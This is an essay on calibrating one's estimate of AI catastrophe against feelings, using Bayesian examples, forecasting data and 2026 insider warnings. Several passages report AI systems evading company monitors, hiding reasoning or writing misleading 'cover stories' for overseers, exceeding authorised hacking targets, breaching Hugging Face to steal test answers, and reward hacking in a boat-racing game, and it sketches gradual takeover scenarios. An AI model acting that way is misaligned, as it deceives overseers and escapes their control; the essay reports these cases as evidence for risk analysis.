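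Someone who expects GPT-6 to frighten them could decide now to dismiss that fear. Carlsmith calls this a judgement call, but he generally sides with his future self, who will have seen more. He is especially inclined to trust people with close experience of something when the difficulty is grasping what it means. He gives the example of war, where a journalist may have the accurate casualty figures but a soldier better understands what a casualty is.

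That comparison supports less than he wants. The soldier understands better than the journalist how bad a death is, but may well have a worse idea of how many men will die. A 50% chance of doom is a claim about likelihood, and people can come to appreciate how terrible an outcome would be without learning how likely it is. Being close to a powerful model improves an estimate of likelihood in two ways. The person may notice facts about the model that they didn't know, or may start to take seriously a possibility they had dismissed. If neither has happened, they shouldn't raise their estimate just because they are more afraid.

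Someone afraid of flying can tell from 30 safe landings that her fear is a phobia, but nobody has a comparable record for judging fear of superhuman machines.

People can also react too little to AI they see up close because, as Carlsmith notes, they get used to things fast. An ability that sounded frightening in a forecast may seem harmless once it is part of ordinary life. Calm may also be justified because the forecast was wrong, as when machines beat people at chess and this meant less than some had expected. Carlsmith therefore thinks his future self's calm should count just as his fear would, rather than be dismissed as bias.

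This is fair, but both reactions have to pass the same test. If someone is calmer because a model behaved well in situations where they expected it to behave badly, they have learned something. If they are calmer because they have used it every day for six months and have grown used to it, they probably haven't, and their estimate of the risk should not change.

The reader who objected to the bets also argued against Carlsmith that nobody receives messages from a future self, and that people making predictions have only their present knowledge and reasoning. That is true, so the method can be no better than a person's ability to picture what they will see.

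### A failure of imagination

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review of a technical paper on AI risk, agrees with Carlsmith that something goes wrong when people are alarmed by a model they predicted, but argues that the error isn't mainly one of calibration. Its main reply is that the error begins earlier, because the gut is a "lazy narrator" and people fail to picture in any detail the future they say they expect.

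The writer's remedy is to tell stories about how an argument would play out in the world, and the review includes two. In one, AI takes over much office work and even runs firms, but it behaves like a conscientious employee and life goes on. In the other, companies gradually hand control to AI systems that are each slightly misaligned, meaning their goals differ a little from the ones people intended. The early failures are small and people correct them. No single machine seizes power, but over several years the systems come to run most of the economy, mainly by dealing with one another, and people lose the ability to take it back.

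This explains some of Carlsmith's examples well. He hadn't imagined a talking machine, so it was hard for him to form a sensible expectation about one. It also explains the 20% estimate in the GPT-6 example, where the person guessed low because they hadn't imagined the model. On this reading, the two diagnoses are compatible, because poor imagination caused the poor estimate.

Stories can also mislead. Each detail added to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen. Vividness also makes people more afraid without making the outcome more probable. Someone who spends an evening imagining only the second story will probably raise their estimate of the risk without a better reason to. The reviewer avoids this by telling both stories. Imagining a catastrophe year by year made the claim clear enough to judge, but the reviewer still had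 to judge it, and doubted that the technical paper had shown a catastrophe to be likely.

### Checking old estimates against GPT-6

Carlsmith's example can now be checked. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Most people who wrote "scary smart" in 2023 would have to agree that this model qualifies, and those who disagree may have raised their standard since then without noticing.

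A reader who wrote down estimates in 2023 can start with the probability they gave for doom *if* the model turned out to be scary smart. If they wrote 50%, the model's intelligence alone should have moved their overall estimate to 50%. If they wrote 20% and are now at 50%, its intelligence can't explain the increase, because the 20% already assumed it. Either something else surprised them or the 20% was a mistake. A reader who wrote 50% and now feels that 5% is about right also needs to explain the change, and may only have got used to the technology.

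Other evidence points both ways. In a test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, OpenAI found that the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, and that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to try. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some development for two weeks in the summer after models it was testing were involved in the Hugging Face breach. Someone who expected worse behaviour from a model this capable has a reason to lower their 2023 figure, and someone who expected its reasoning to stay easy to read has a reason to raise theirs.

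Some people did write such estimates down. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, in April and May 2023. The researchers asked participants for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They also asked how likely various events were by 2030, and what the risk would be if each one happened. The table gives the median answers for two events. The researchers calculated the last column from the other answers.

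| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 23.75% |
| | Sceptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.78% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |

AI has since solved novel mathematical problems, years before the deadline and against the odds that both groups gave. But neither group had expected this to matter much to the risk. A typical sceptic whose estimate has risen from 0.1% to 5% because of the mathematics is therefore contradicting their own forecast. They may be right to do so, but they should recognise that they have changed their mind about what the mathematics implies, and explain why.

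The other event would have moved the sceptics much more, multiplying their estimate by ten. They gave it a 1% chance, well below the 10% limit set by the 1/*x* rule. The Hugging Face breach looks like a step towards it, but breaking into one company's systems doesn't demonstrate all the abilities listed in the question.

These records also show that a striking new model doesn't have to make people more worried. GPT-4 had just come out when the study began, at about the time Carlsmith was becoming alarmed. Over the two months, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, three of the six said this was because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Presumably they had already allowed for better models and were surprised only by the reaction.

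Anyone repeating the exercise should choose clearer events than "scary smart". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete a 3.4-hour software task with 80% success. That leaves much less room for reinterpretation. Even so, passing every one of these checks shows only that a person's estimates are consistent. Someone who went from 42% to 50% exactly as planned could still be badly wrong about the danger.

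### The personal cost

Carlsmith wants people's instincts to catch up with their reasoning, and this can hurt them. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* describes six months in which its writer came to feel, and not only to think, that they would die one day and that AI might be dangerous. They became depressed and lost much of their motivation to work. They put off their exams, ran their university's effective altruism group badly, and cared less about helping others and more about their own survival.

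The writer did examine their beliefs about AI much more closely and thinks their views on AI safety improved somewhat, but not enough to justify the harm. They also give reasons why others might fare better. They had always been good at acting on beliefs they didn't feel, so they had little to gain from feeling them. They had a history of obsessive rumination, and other things were going wrong in their life at the time. Since the fear of death and the fear of AI arrived together, it is hard to know how much harm the fear of AI did by itself.

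Carlsmith had briefly warned that making horrible things vivid isn't always productive. He replied to the writer that how to handle one's feelings well in practice is a separate question from what they reveal about one's beliefs. But the writer reported that feeling their beliefs had, on balance, made them worse at forming true ones, because they could no longer think as clearly. The two questions were therefore less separate for this writer. If the exercise impairs someone's thinking in this way, it fails even as a way of improving an estimate.

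The writer advises people who can act on a belief without feeling it, and who have reason to think the feeling would harm them, not to try to feel it. This doesn't mean they should become more optimistic about AI. They can still use most of Carlsmith's method. They can ask what they would conclude if the next model turned out to be as capable as they expect, weight that conclusion by how likely that outcome is, and correct an estimate from 18% to 42% on paper without lying awake over it.

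## Using a feeling to find what an analysis has missed

A frightening week has raised Ruth's estimate, and she can't find out why by arithmetic alone. She has to work out exactly what she is afraid of and then check it. On this view, she should treat a change in feeling as a prompt to investigate, and change her estimate only if she finds a reason.

### How emotions prompt a search for reasons

The philosopher Michael Brady defends a general form of this view in his book *Emotional Insight* (2013). He treats an emotion as a two-stage process. A walker who meets a bull in a field is frightened at once, because people evolved to react to a few kinds of threat quickly and without much discrimination. The fear then keeps the walker's attention on the bull, which Brady thinks is meant to make the walker check whether the first reaction was right, for instance by looking for a fence.

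In *Emotional Insight* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2016), a short summary of his book, Brady contrasts fear with eyesight. A driver who sees a car in the outside lane believes it is there without wanting further evidence, but a frightened walker does want more evidence of danger. Brady therefore concludes that fear alone is never a sufficient reason to believe there is danger.

Fear can still stand in for reasons that a person hasn't yet identified, as John Monteleone explains in a review of *Emotional Insight*. Someone afraid of a lion may treat the fear as a sign of danger until they notice the lion's claws and teeth, which then replace the fear as the reason for the belief. This avoids double counting, and they now understand why the lion is dangerous. Ruth needs that kind of understanding, since she can't tell from "AI is dangerous" which of her assumptions to change.

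Brady believes that people don't normally infer danger from their fear alone. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* describes experiments by Arntz and colleagues that support this only for some people. Participants rated the danger in short scripts that varied in both the facts and the emotional response. People without an anxiety disorder relied mainly on the facts, while anxious patients inferred danger from the anxious response. So the people who are frightened most often may also be the least likely to look for what their analysis has missed.

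Monteleone (2017), in *Attention, Emotion, and Evaluative Understanding*, doubts that emotions aim at understanding at all. His example is a dangerous driver who becomes furious when someone honks at him. The anger keeps the driver's attention on the other person's offence, which spares him from admitting that he nearly caused an accident. Monteleone also argues that emotional attention harms understanding unless the person has the right skills and motives. Brady himself says that people need good habits of attention to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already think. The two philosophers disagree about the nature of emotion, but both views imply that a frightened person has to search with some care.

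### Doubts about existential risk

People who feel too little concern can also look for what their analysis has missed. *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* (owencb, 2024) describes a respected professional who worked on existential risk, or "x-risk", but didn't find it motivating in the way that poverty or animal welfare was. Its author, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thinks that existential risk should be one of the world's top priorities and that AI is its most serious source, but he still encourages people in this position to name their doubts, talk about them and write them down.

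His practical reason is that people who use arguments to override their instincts will probably do a poor job of choosing what to work on from day to day. His other reason is that everyone benefits from the result, because either somebody has finally put a sound doubt into words or people who share a mistaken one can read why it is wrong. He accepts that nobody should trust their gut about existential risk without hearing the arguments. But he thinks that because people first meet the subject through explicit arguments, they tend to forget that they might know something relevant that they haven't yet made explicit.

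A search can turn up a missing step in an estimate. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, a commenter called Fin listed several sceptical thoughts, including that arguments for an AI takeover don't obviously show that AI would kill everyone. Someone who assumes that a takeover would mean extinction has left out that step. If they put the chance of takeover at 10% and decide that it would lead to extinction half the time, they should lower their estimate for extinction to 5% and keep their estimate for takeover at 10%.

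Another commenter, who works on reducing animal suffering, had talked to about a dozen people in AI safety and still had no gut feeling that AI risk deserved their energy. When they set out their reasons, the main one was that an AI faithful to humanity's present values might go on neglecting animals, so they weren't sure that preventing an AI catastrophe would make the future better. If they had taken their lack of feeling as a sign that a catastrophe was unlikely, they would have changed their estimate of its probability when their doubt was about the value of preventing it.

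### A procedure

Neither Brady nor Cotton-Barratt gives detailed instructions, but a workable version of the search has six steps:

1. Write down the feeling, what triggered it and your current estimate before you read anything more.
2. Look for unrelated causes, such as lost sleep, illness or a quarrel.
3. Name the claim that the feeling responds to. "AI is terrifying" is too vague to check, but "the company wouldn't notice if its model copied itself" can be true or false.
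4. Find that claim in your explicit model. It may be one of the factors, an assumption behind a factor, or missing altogether.
5. Change the model only for reasons that you could give to someone who doesn't share the feeling.
6. Write down whatever part of the feeling you still can't explain.

The steps are the same for a sudden calm or a burst of enthusiasm.

Reasonable evidence supports looking for unrelated causes. Sundelin and Holding (2022), in *Trait Anxiety Does Not Predict the Anxiogenic Response to Sleep Deprivation*, studied 182 people who lost a whole night's sleep and 67 who slept too little for two nights. Both groups became more anxious, and usually calm people were affected as much as usually anxious ones, so a steady temperament is no reason to skip this step. The average effect is modest, however. *The new science of sleep* reports a pooled figure of 0.39 standard deviations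 from 34 studies, which would make a typical tired person more anxious than about 65% of rested people. A bad night could explain some unease, but it is a less convincing explanation for a week of terror.

Identifying the cause of a feeling may also weaken the feeling's influence. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, Yip and Côté predicted that unrelated anxiety would reduce risk-taking less among people who were good at telling what had caused their emotions, and their first experiment confirmed it. PsyPost's *Higher emotional intelligence leads to better decision making* reports that in another experiment, about signing up for a flu clinic, people who were worse at this could also block the influence once they learned that their anxiety was unrelated to the decision. Both experiments measured choices, not probability estimates, and the wider evidence that unrelated fear changes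 risky choices is weak, but identifying the cause takes only a minute.

### An example with numbers

Suppose Ruth's colleague Sam thinks an AI catastrophe by 2050 requires three things. Companies have to build AI systems that outperform people at almost everything, one of these systems has to try to take control, and people have to fail to stop it. He gives these steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.25, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives 3%.

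Sam reads about the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face and feels afraid for days. The table shows two ways his search might end.

| Step | Before the fear | If he finds relevant evidence | If the cause is lost sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build such systems | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One tries to take control | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People fail to stop it | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe | 3% | 6% | 3% |

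In the first case, Sam realises he is afraid that nobody would notice such an attempt in time. This fear concerns the last factor in his estimate, which he had set at 0.25 partly because he assumed that a company's staff could read a model's written reasoning and spot a dangerous plan. He checks and finds OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra, which suggest that spotting plans this way is getting harder. He raises the factor to 0.5, which doubles his total to 6%.

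He should also ask whether the evidence is strong enough for a change that large. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, so he is treating the test results as three times as likely if people would fail to stop the system as if they would succeed, which is a lot to conclude from one company's tests. If the results were 1.5 times as likely instead, the last factor would rise to a third and the total to 4%.

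Even if Sam became certain that people would fail, the model's total would rise only to 0.6 × 0.2 × 1, or 12%. If his gut feeling is 30%, then either he also doubts one of the first two factors, his model has left out some other route to catastrophe, or 30% is too high.

In the second case, Sam's notes show that his baby had kept him awake for three nights and that he was worried about his mortgage. He had already allowed for weak monitoring when he chose 0.25, and after a weekend of good sleep the same article hardly bothers him, so he keeps his estimate at 3%.

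Both explanations could be true at once. If Sam was frightened because he was tired, and the fright led him to find test results he hadn't known about, those results are just as informative as they would have been if he had slept well.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

In 2019, Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on the methods behind modern AI, read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. In it, Russell, a computer scientist, warns that people could lose control of a highly capable AI whose behaviour doesn't match their intentions. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio says that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't fully digested what it meant emotionally for him and his career, and that he went on feeling good about his research.

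He was calm partly because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also suggests a less respectable reason, which is that researchers find it painful to think their work could be very destructive, so they tend to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

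When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio had a reaction that TIME calls "visceral", and he needed all winter and much of the spring to begin to adjust. By his own account, he first looked for the chatbot's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, although he thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

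Bengio was moved partly by new evidence. He had not expected AI to master language so soon, and he had thought better reasoning might require ingredients nobody had yet found. This evidence bears on when human-level AI will arrive, so in a model like Sam's it would raise the first factor, the chance that companies build such systems by a given date. Bengio could have justified that change without feeling any dread.

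The rest was old evidence that he finally used. After his concern had grown, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That had also been true in 2019, and if he had given Russell's argument its full weight then, the same fact would have given him no reason to raise his estimate again in 2023. He says that he had looked the other way, so a higher estimate in 2023 would have corrected that omission and would not have meant that AI had become harder to control since 2019.

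The new evidence made the old evidence more relevant. Bengio had imagined that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, so he thought it was too early to design safety measures for it. Once existing methods seemed to be getting close to human level, Russell's warning applied to the kind of system that Bengio was helping to build.

This fits Brady's account fairly well, since the concern came before the reading and the reading gave Bengio a reason he could state. But Bengio described this after he had changed his mind, and hindsight bias may have made his reasoning look more orderly than it was. He also gives no probability of catastrophe for either year, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from old. His love for his 20-month-old grandchild, which he also mentions, explains why a catastrophe would matter so much to him, but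 it has no bearing on how likely one is, and he doesn't suggest that it does.

### Frightened people may look only for danger

A search prompted by a feeling is of little use if it can only confirm that feeling. In *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, Albertson and Gadarian asked some Americans to think about what worried them about immigration, then let them choose news stories to read. The anxious participants read more about immigration, but they were drawn to stories about crime and welfare abuse. Anxious Democrats and Republicans chose threatening stories equally often, but only the Republicans became more likely to remember and agree with them. What people took from their reading therefore depended heavily on what they already believed.

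Not every experiment finds this bias. *Anxiety Selectively Increases Information-Seeking in Response to Large Changes* (2022) reports two laboratory studies, with 42 and 48 participants. Anxious people did not gather more negative information than others, but they did gather more information after a large change in their environment. That would be a sensible reaction to a surprising new AI model, but the studies were small and used an artificial task. Someone reading about AI late at night is probably more like the participants in the immigration study, because newspapers and social media offer a steady supply of alarming stories.

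People search for information more fairly when they expect to debate an opponent. The University Record describes an experiment by Nicholas Valentino and colleagues during the 2004 American presidential campaign, in which 305 people, mostly students, could browse both candidates' websites. Anxious participants stayed on their preferred candidate's site when they had no reason to think a balanced search would be useful, but looked for information on both sides when they knew they would have to defend their views in a debate. Before he reads anything, Sam could arrange to explain his conclusion to a colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

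He should also ask questions whose answers could raise his estimate or lower it, such as how often monitors catch a model that tries to evade them. The number of stories he can find about AI escaping control is hardly evidence, because he will find plenty whether or not control is getting harder.

Calm people can be just as biased in what they look for. Bengio first responded to ChatGPT by looking for its mistakes, which briefly reassured him that it was still far from human reasoning. Pessimism can also be comfortable. Violet Hour, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people find it much easier to admit to a wrong conclusion than to faulty reasoning. Someone who prides themselves on having seen the danger early may therefore resist good news about AI.

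### When the search becomes rumination

One commenter replying to Cotton-Barratt compares exploring doubts to "rage therapy", in which people scream and hit things in the mistaken belief that this will get their anger out. The commenter thinks most people should remind themselves that doubts about existential risk are normal and get on with their work. Another person answers that this kind of criticism is valuable in a community where everyone else seems to assume doom is nearly certain. It may help the community, but an individual can still waste months on an unproductive question.

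The kind of question a person asks seems to matter. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* distinguishes abstract questions with no obvious answer, such as "what if I never get over this?", from concrete ones, such as "what can I do next?". People with generalised anxiety disorder described their worries more abstractly than other people did, and less abstractly after therapy. Researchers have linked concrete thinking to better problem solving, though this doesn't prove that one causes the other. "What if we all die?" has no natural stopping point, but Sam can finish checking whether monitors work as well as he had assumed.

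Setting a fixed time for the search may also help. In *Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective*, Krzikalla, Buhlmann and colleagues (2024) taught patients to put off worrying until a set time later in the day and to spend no more than 30 minutes on it. The patients did this for six days between two therapy sessions. Afterwards, treated patients with generalised anxiety disorder averaged 54 on a worry scale from 16 to 80, compared with 62 for those still waiting for treatment.

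Postponing worry showed no clear advantage for patients with hypochondriasis, a persistent fear of having a serious illness. These patients may be the closer comparison for people worried about AI, because they also fear one particular hidden disaster. But there were only 35 of them, and the treated group happened to start out more worried, so the result is hard to interpret. None of the patients sought help for fear of AI, and although postponing worry made it less intense, it did not necessarily make anyone's conclusions more accurate.

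Seth Herd, who works full time on existential risk, points out in a comment on the post that analysis can't completely settle doubts about a situation this complicated. He recommends examining them anyway, and considers when to stop a judgement call. Sam might reasonably stop when he has checked the claim he named and another hour of reading seems unlikely to change any of his three factors. Someone prone to obsessive worry may do better to leave the search to a friend.

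### Intuitions that people can't explain

A rule that allows changes only for stated reasons might discard good intuitions. The nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies were right before they could say how they knew. Fin formed the view by reading many arguments and then checking their gut feeling, and later admitted that the neat list of sceptical thoughts misrepresented this process. Harrison (2021) argues in *Affective justification* that an emotion can justify a belief when it comes from a learned emotional skill.

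The rule allows for learned skill, because a record of success is a reason that someone can state. The engineer who reviews code written by AI agents may not know why a change bothers her, but she can show her manager how well her unease has predicted hidden faults. The manager can act on that record without sharing her unease. The nurses' hospitals could have kept the same kind of record.

Nobody has such a record for dread of extinction, so the rule could lead someone to ignore a feeling that is correct. But the expected loss is small if the feeling adds little information to the arguments that provoked it.

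A vague feeling can be worth exploring before it is given any weight in the estimate. Another reply to Fin says that doubts don't have to be as precise as those on the list to be worth exploring, which is why the last step of the procedure is to write down what remains unexplained. If Sam notes that he is still uneasy about people's ability to stop a system and doesn't know why, he leaves that factor unchanged for now, but if he writes the same note after four quite different news stories, he knows to examine that assumption next.

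## How much other people's reported fear should count

Ruth and Sam can check their estimates only against what they know. Ruth's own fear adds almost nothing to the arguments that caused it, but someone else's fear can be evidence for her, because it may have a cause she hasn't considered.

Suppose her friend Nadia works at an AI company and has spent a month testing an unreleased model. Nadia phones, sounding frightened, and says only that she isn't allowed to discuss her work. Companies do keep such models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model in August that the company had no plans to release.

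Ruth wonders whether Nadia has seen the model hide its plans from the company's monitors. She thinks a month of testing would reveal this with probability 0.6 if AI is on course for catastrophe and 0.2 if it isn't. She also thinks Nadia would sound frightened on the call with probability 0.8 if she had seen it and 0.3 if she hadn't, because the job is stressful anyway. The probability that Nadia sounds frightened is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 if AI is on course for catastrophe, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises Ruth's probability that AI is on course for catastrophe from 10% to about 14%.

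Later, Nadia is free to explain. If she did see the model hide its plans, Ruth can use that fact directly, with a ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3. Her credence should then be 25%, and she should not raise it further because of Nadia's fear. If Nadia didn't see that and was only afraid of losing her job, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and Ruth's credence should fall to about 5%. Ruth therefore learns much more from asking Nadia what frightened her than from knowing that she was frightened.

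### Ten frightened people

If ten insiders are frightened instead of one, the effect on Ruth's estimate depends on how they became frightened. Each case in the table starts from 10% and uses the numbers from Nadia's call.

| Why ten people report fear | Combined ratio | Ruth's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each has separate evidence | 57.7 | 86.5% |
| All ten watched the same test | 3 | 25% |
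| Nine are repeating what the tenth told them | 1.5 | 14% |

In the top row, the reports are independent. If Ruth already knew whether the danger was high or low, hearing one report would not change how likely she thought the next one was. She can therefore multiply her odds by 1.5 for each of the ten reports, which takes them from 1:9 to 57.7:9.

Ten people who watched the same test can make Ruth almost certain that it went badly. But a bad result is only three times as likely if the danger is high as if it isn't, so her probability that the danger is high can't go above 25%, however many people watched. If nine of the ten are just passing on the tenth person's fear, she has evidence from only one person.

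Most real groups fall in between. If the ten belong to three teams, and each team is repeating the fear of one member who has separate evidence, the combined ratio is about 3.4 and Ruth's estimate should be 27%. Assuming full independence soon gives absurd answers. With a ratio of 1.5 each, 30 independent reports would raise her estimate from 10% to above 99.99%, and over a thousand people signed a single letter in 2026.

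### What AI company staff said in 2026

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, after OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

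In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two senior colleagues who publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

On 24 November, Mills published an Axios report on staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubt that their strongest models can be released safely. It draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

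These warnings overlap. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July letter, so counting it separately from the September statements counts them twice. Some of the unnamed sources may have signed it too. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI has described publicly, also prompted many of the warnings. Once Ruth has accounted for the breach, the alarm of people reacting to it should hardly change her estimate, even if there are hundreds of them.

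The November report has the most information she couldn't have found elsewhere, because it describes how unreleased models behaved. She could reasonably treat the year's warnings as two or three separate pieces of evidence. If each multiplied her odds by 1.5, her estimate would rise from 10% to between 20% and 27%. That range is a guess, and it is too high if she had already assumed that companies were seeing such behaviour.

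### What a signature shows

Readers can easily see more fear in the letter than its signatories expressed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concludes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. But he also praises the wording for letting people sign without thinking a slowdown was needed yet or holding any particular view of the risks.

The letter's signature count gives equal weight to people whose comments express very different levels of concern. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the day the letter appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories, 70 of whom had left a comment. David Clyde of OpenAI felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most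 likely.

Who signed is also hard to interpret. According to a tally quoted by thezvi, which estimated workforce sizes from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. These percentages fit three explanations. Anthropic's staff may have seen more alarming things. People who already feared AI may have chosen to work there, in which case their fear is evidence about recruitment, not about the models. Or staff may have felt some pressure to sign a letter that their chief executive had signed and their employer had endorsed.

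Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said in September that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, this is some evidence against the idea that the fear comes from ignorance, since senior people usually know more. But many senior staff joined when few people outside the field took the danger seriously, and they may have joined because they were already unusually worried, which weakens the evidence.

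Group pressure can also hide fear. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their fear, and a listener who discounts those statements as exaggerated is correcting in the wrong direction.

### The people nobody quotes

Anthropic and OpenAI together have about 16,000 employees, by the same LinkedIn estimates, so two dozen people would be 0.15% of them. In a workforce that large, a good reporter could probably find two dozen frightened people whether the danger was high or low, so finding them is weak evidence. Reporters had found some before. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described significant safety concerns among laboratory staff in March 2024, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described another round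 of warnings that February. The November sources' specific claims about the models are more informative than the number of sources.

Calm employees rarely make news. In *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, Landymore summarises a report by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* from NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Reisner found that many developers were thinking about practical problems, while imagined ones dominated public discussion, including statements by the most prominent developers.

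A survey can reach the people whom reporters don't quote. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4.0% were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

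Karanam calls this a clear corrective to media hype about extinction. The survey does show that the researchers in the headlines are not typical of the field. But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction might still name misinformation because they already see it every day, while someone who puts the chance at 0.1% might name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. The survey could have produced exactly these results even if all 3,718 researchers had put the risk of extinction at 10%.

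The categories also undercount concern about catastrophe, because a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a biological weapon would probably have been counted under malicious use. Few of the researchers are likely to have worked with the unreleased models that frighten people at Anthropic and OpenAI, so their lack of alarm is weak evidence about those models.

### Jack Clark's fear and David Sacks's objection

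A well-known argument about whether to trust an insider's fear began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls that as a child he feared the shapes in his dark bedroom, then switched on the light and saw they were clothes on a chair. He argues that with AI, people have switched on the light and found real creatures. He describes himself as optimistic that people can make AI safe and "deeply afraid" that they might not.

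Clark gives reasons for his fear. Anthropic's tests of its latest model had found many more signs that it was aware of its own situation, and AI systems were starting to write parts of the software used to build their successors. He also recalls a 2016 experiment at OpenAI in which an AI learned to play a boat-racing game. The AI drove its boat in circles, repeatedly setting it on fire, because this earned a higher score than finishing the race. Clark thinks today's language models have the same problem, since their training also rewards an imperfect measure of what people want.

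He says he reached his view reluctantly, as a former journalist with a sceptical temperament. He wants people in the field to be more honest about feeling anxious, excited and worried, and he wants the public to force companies to publish data about whatever makes people anxious.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to a post by Clark the day after the essay appeared. Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was using regulation to protect itself from competitors, and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

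Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes Sacks from May 2025 calling loss of control a legitimate worry that people were hyping far beyond the evidence. His economic argument is also sensible. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, could easily afford it, but a start-up with $5 million in revenue would have to close.

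In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or cheap models. Such exemptions would remove most of the problem in the $10 million example, but a rule that slows all the leaders may still help them stay ahead.

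Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, this doesn't show that the danger is small. A roofer who says your roof is about to leak will earn money if you believe him, and he might say the same about a sound roof, so his opinion is weak evidence. But a photograph of a broken tile is good evidence if it really shows your roof, even if the roofer took it. Clark's fear is like the opinion, and the test results are like the photograph. People can read the results and decide for themselves how worrying they are, and after that Clark's fear should make little difference.

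His bedroom story supports this. The child learned that his fear was wrong by looking, so if the adult's fear is right, it must be because of what he saw with the light on.

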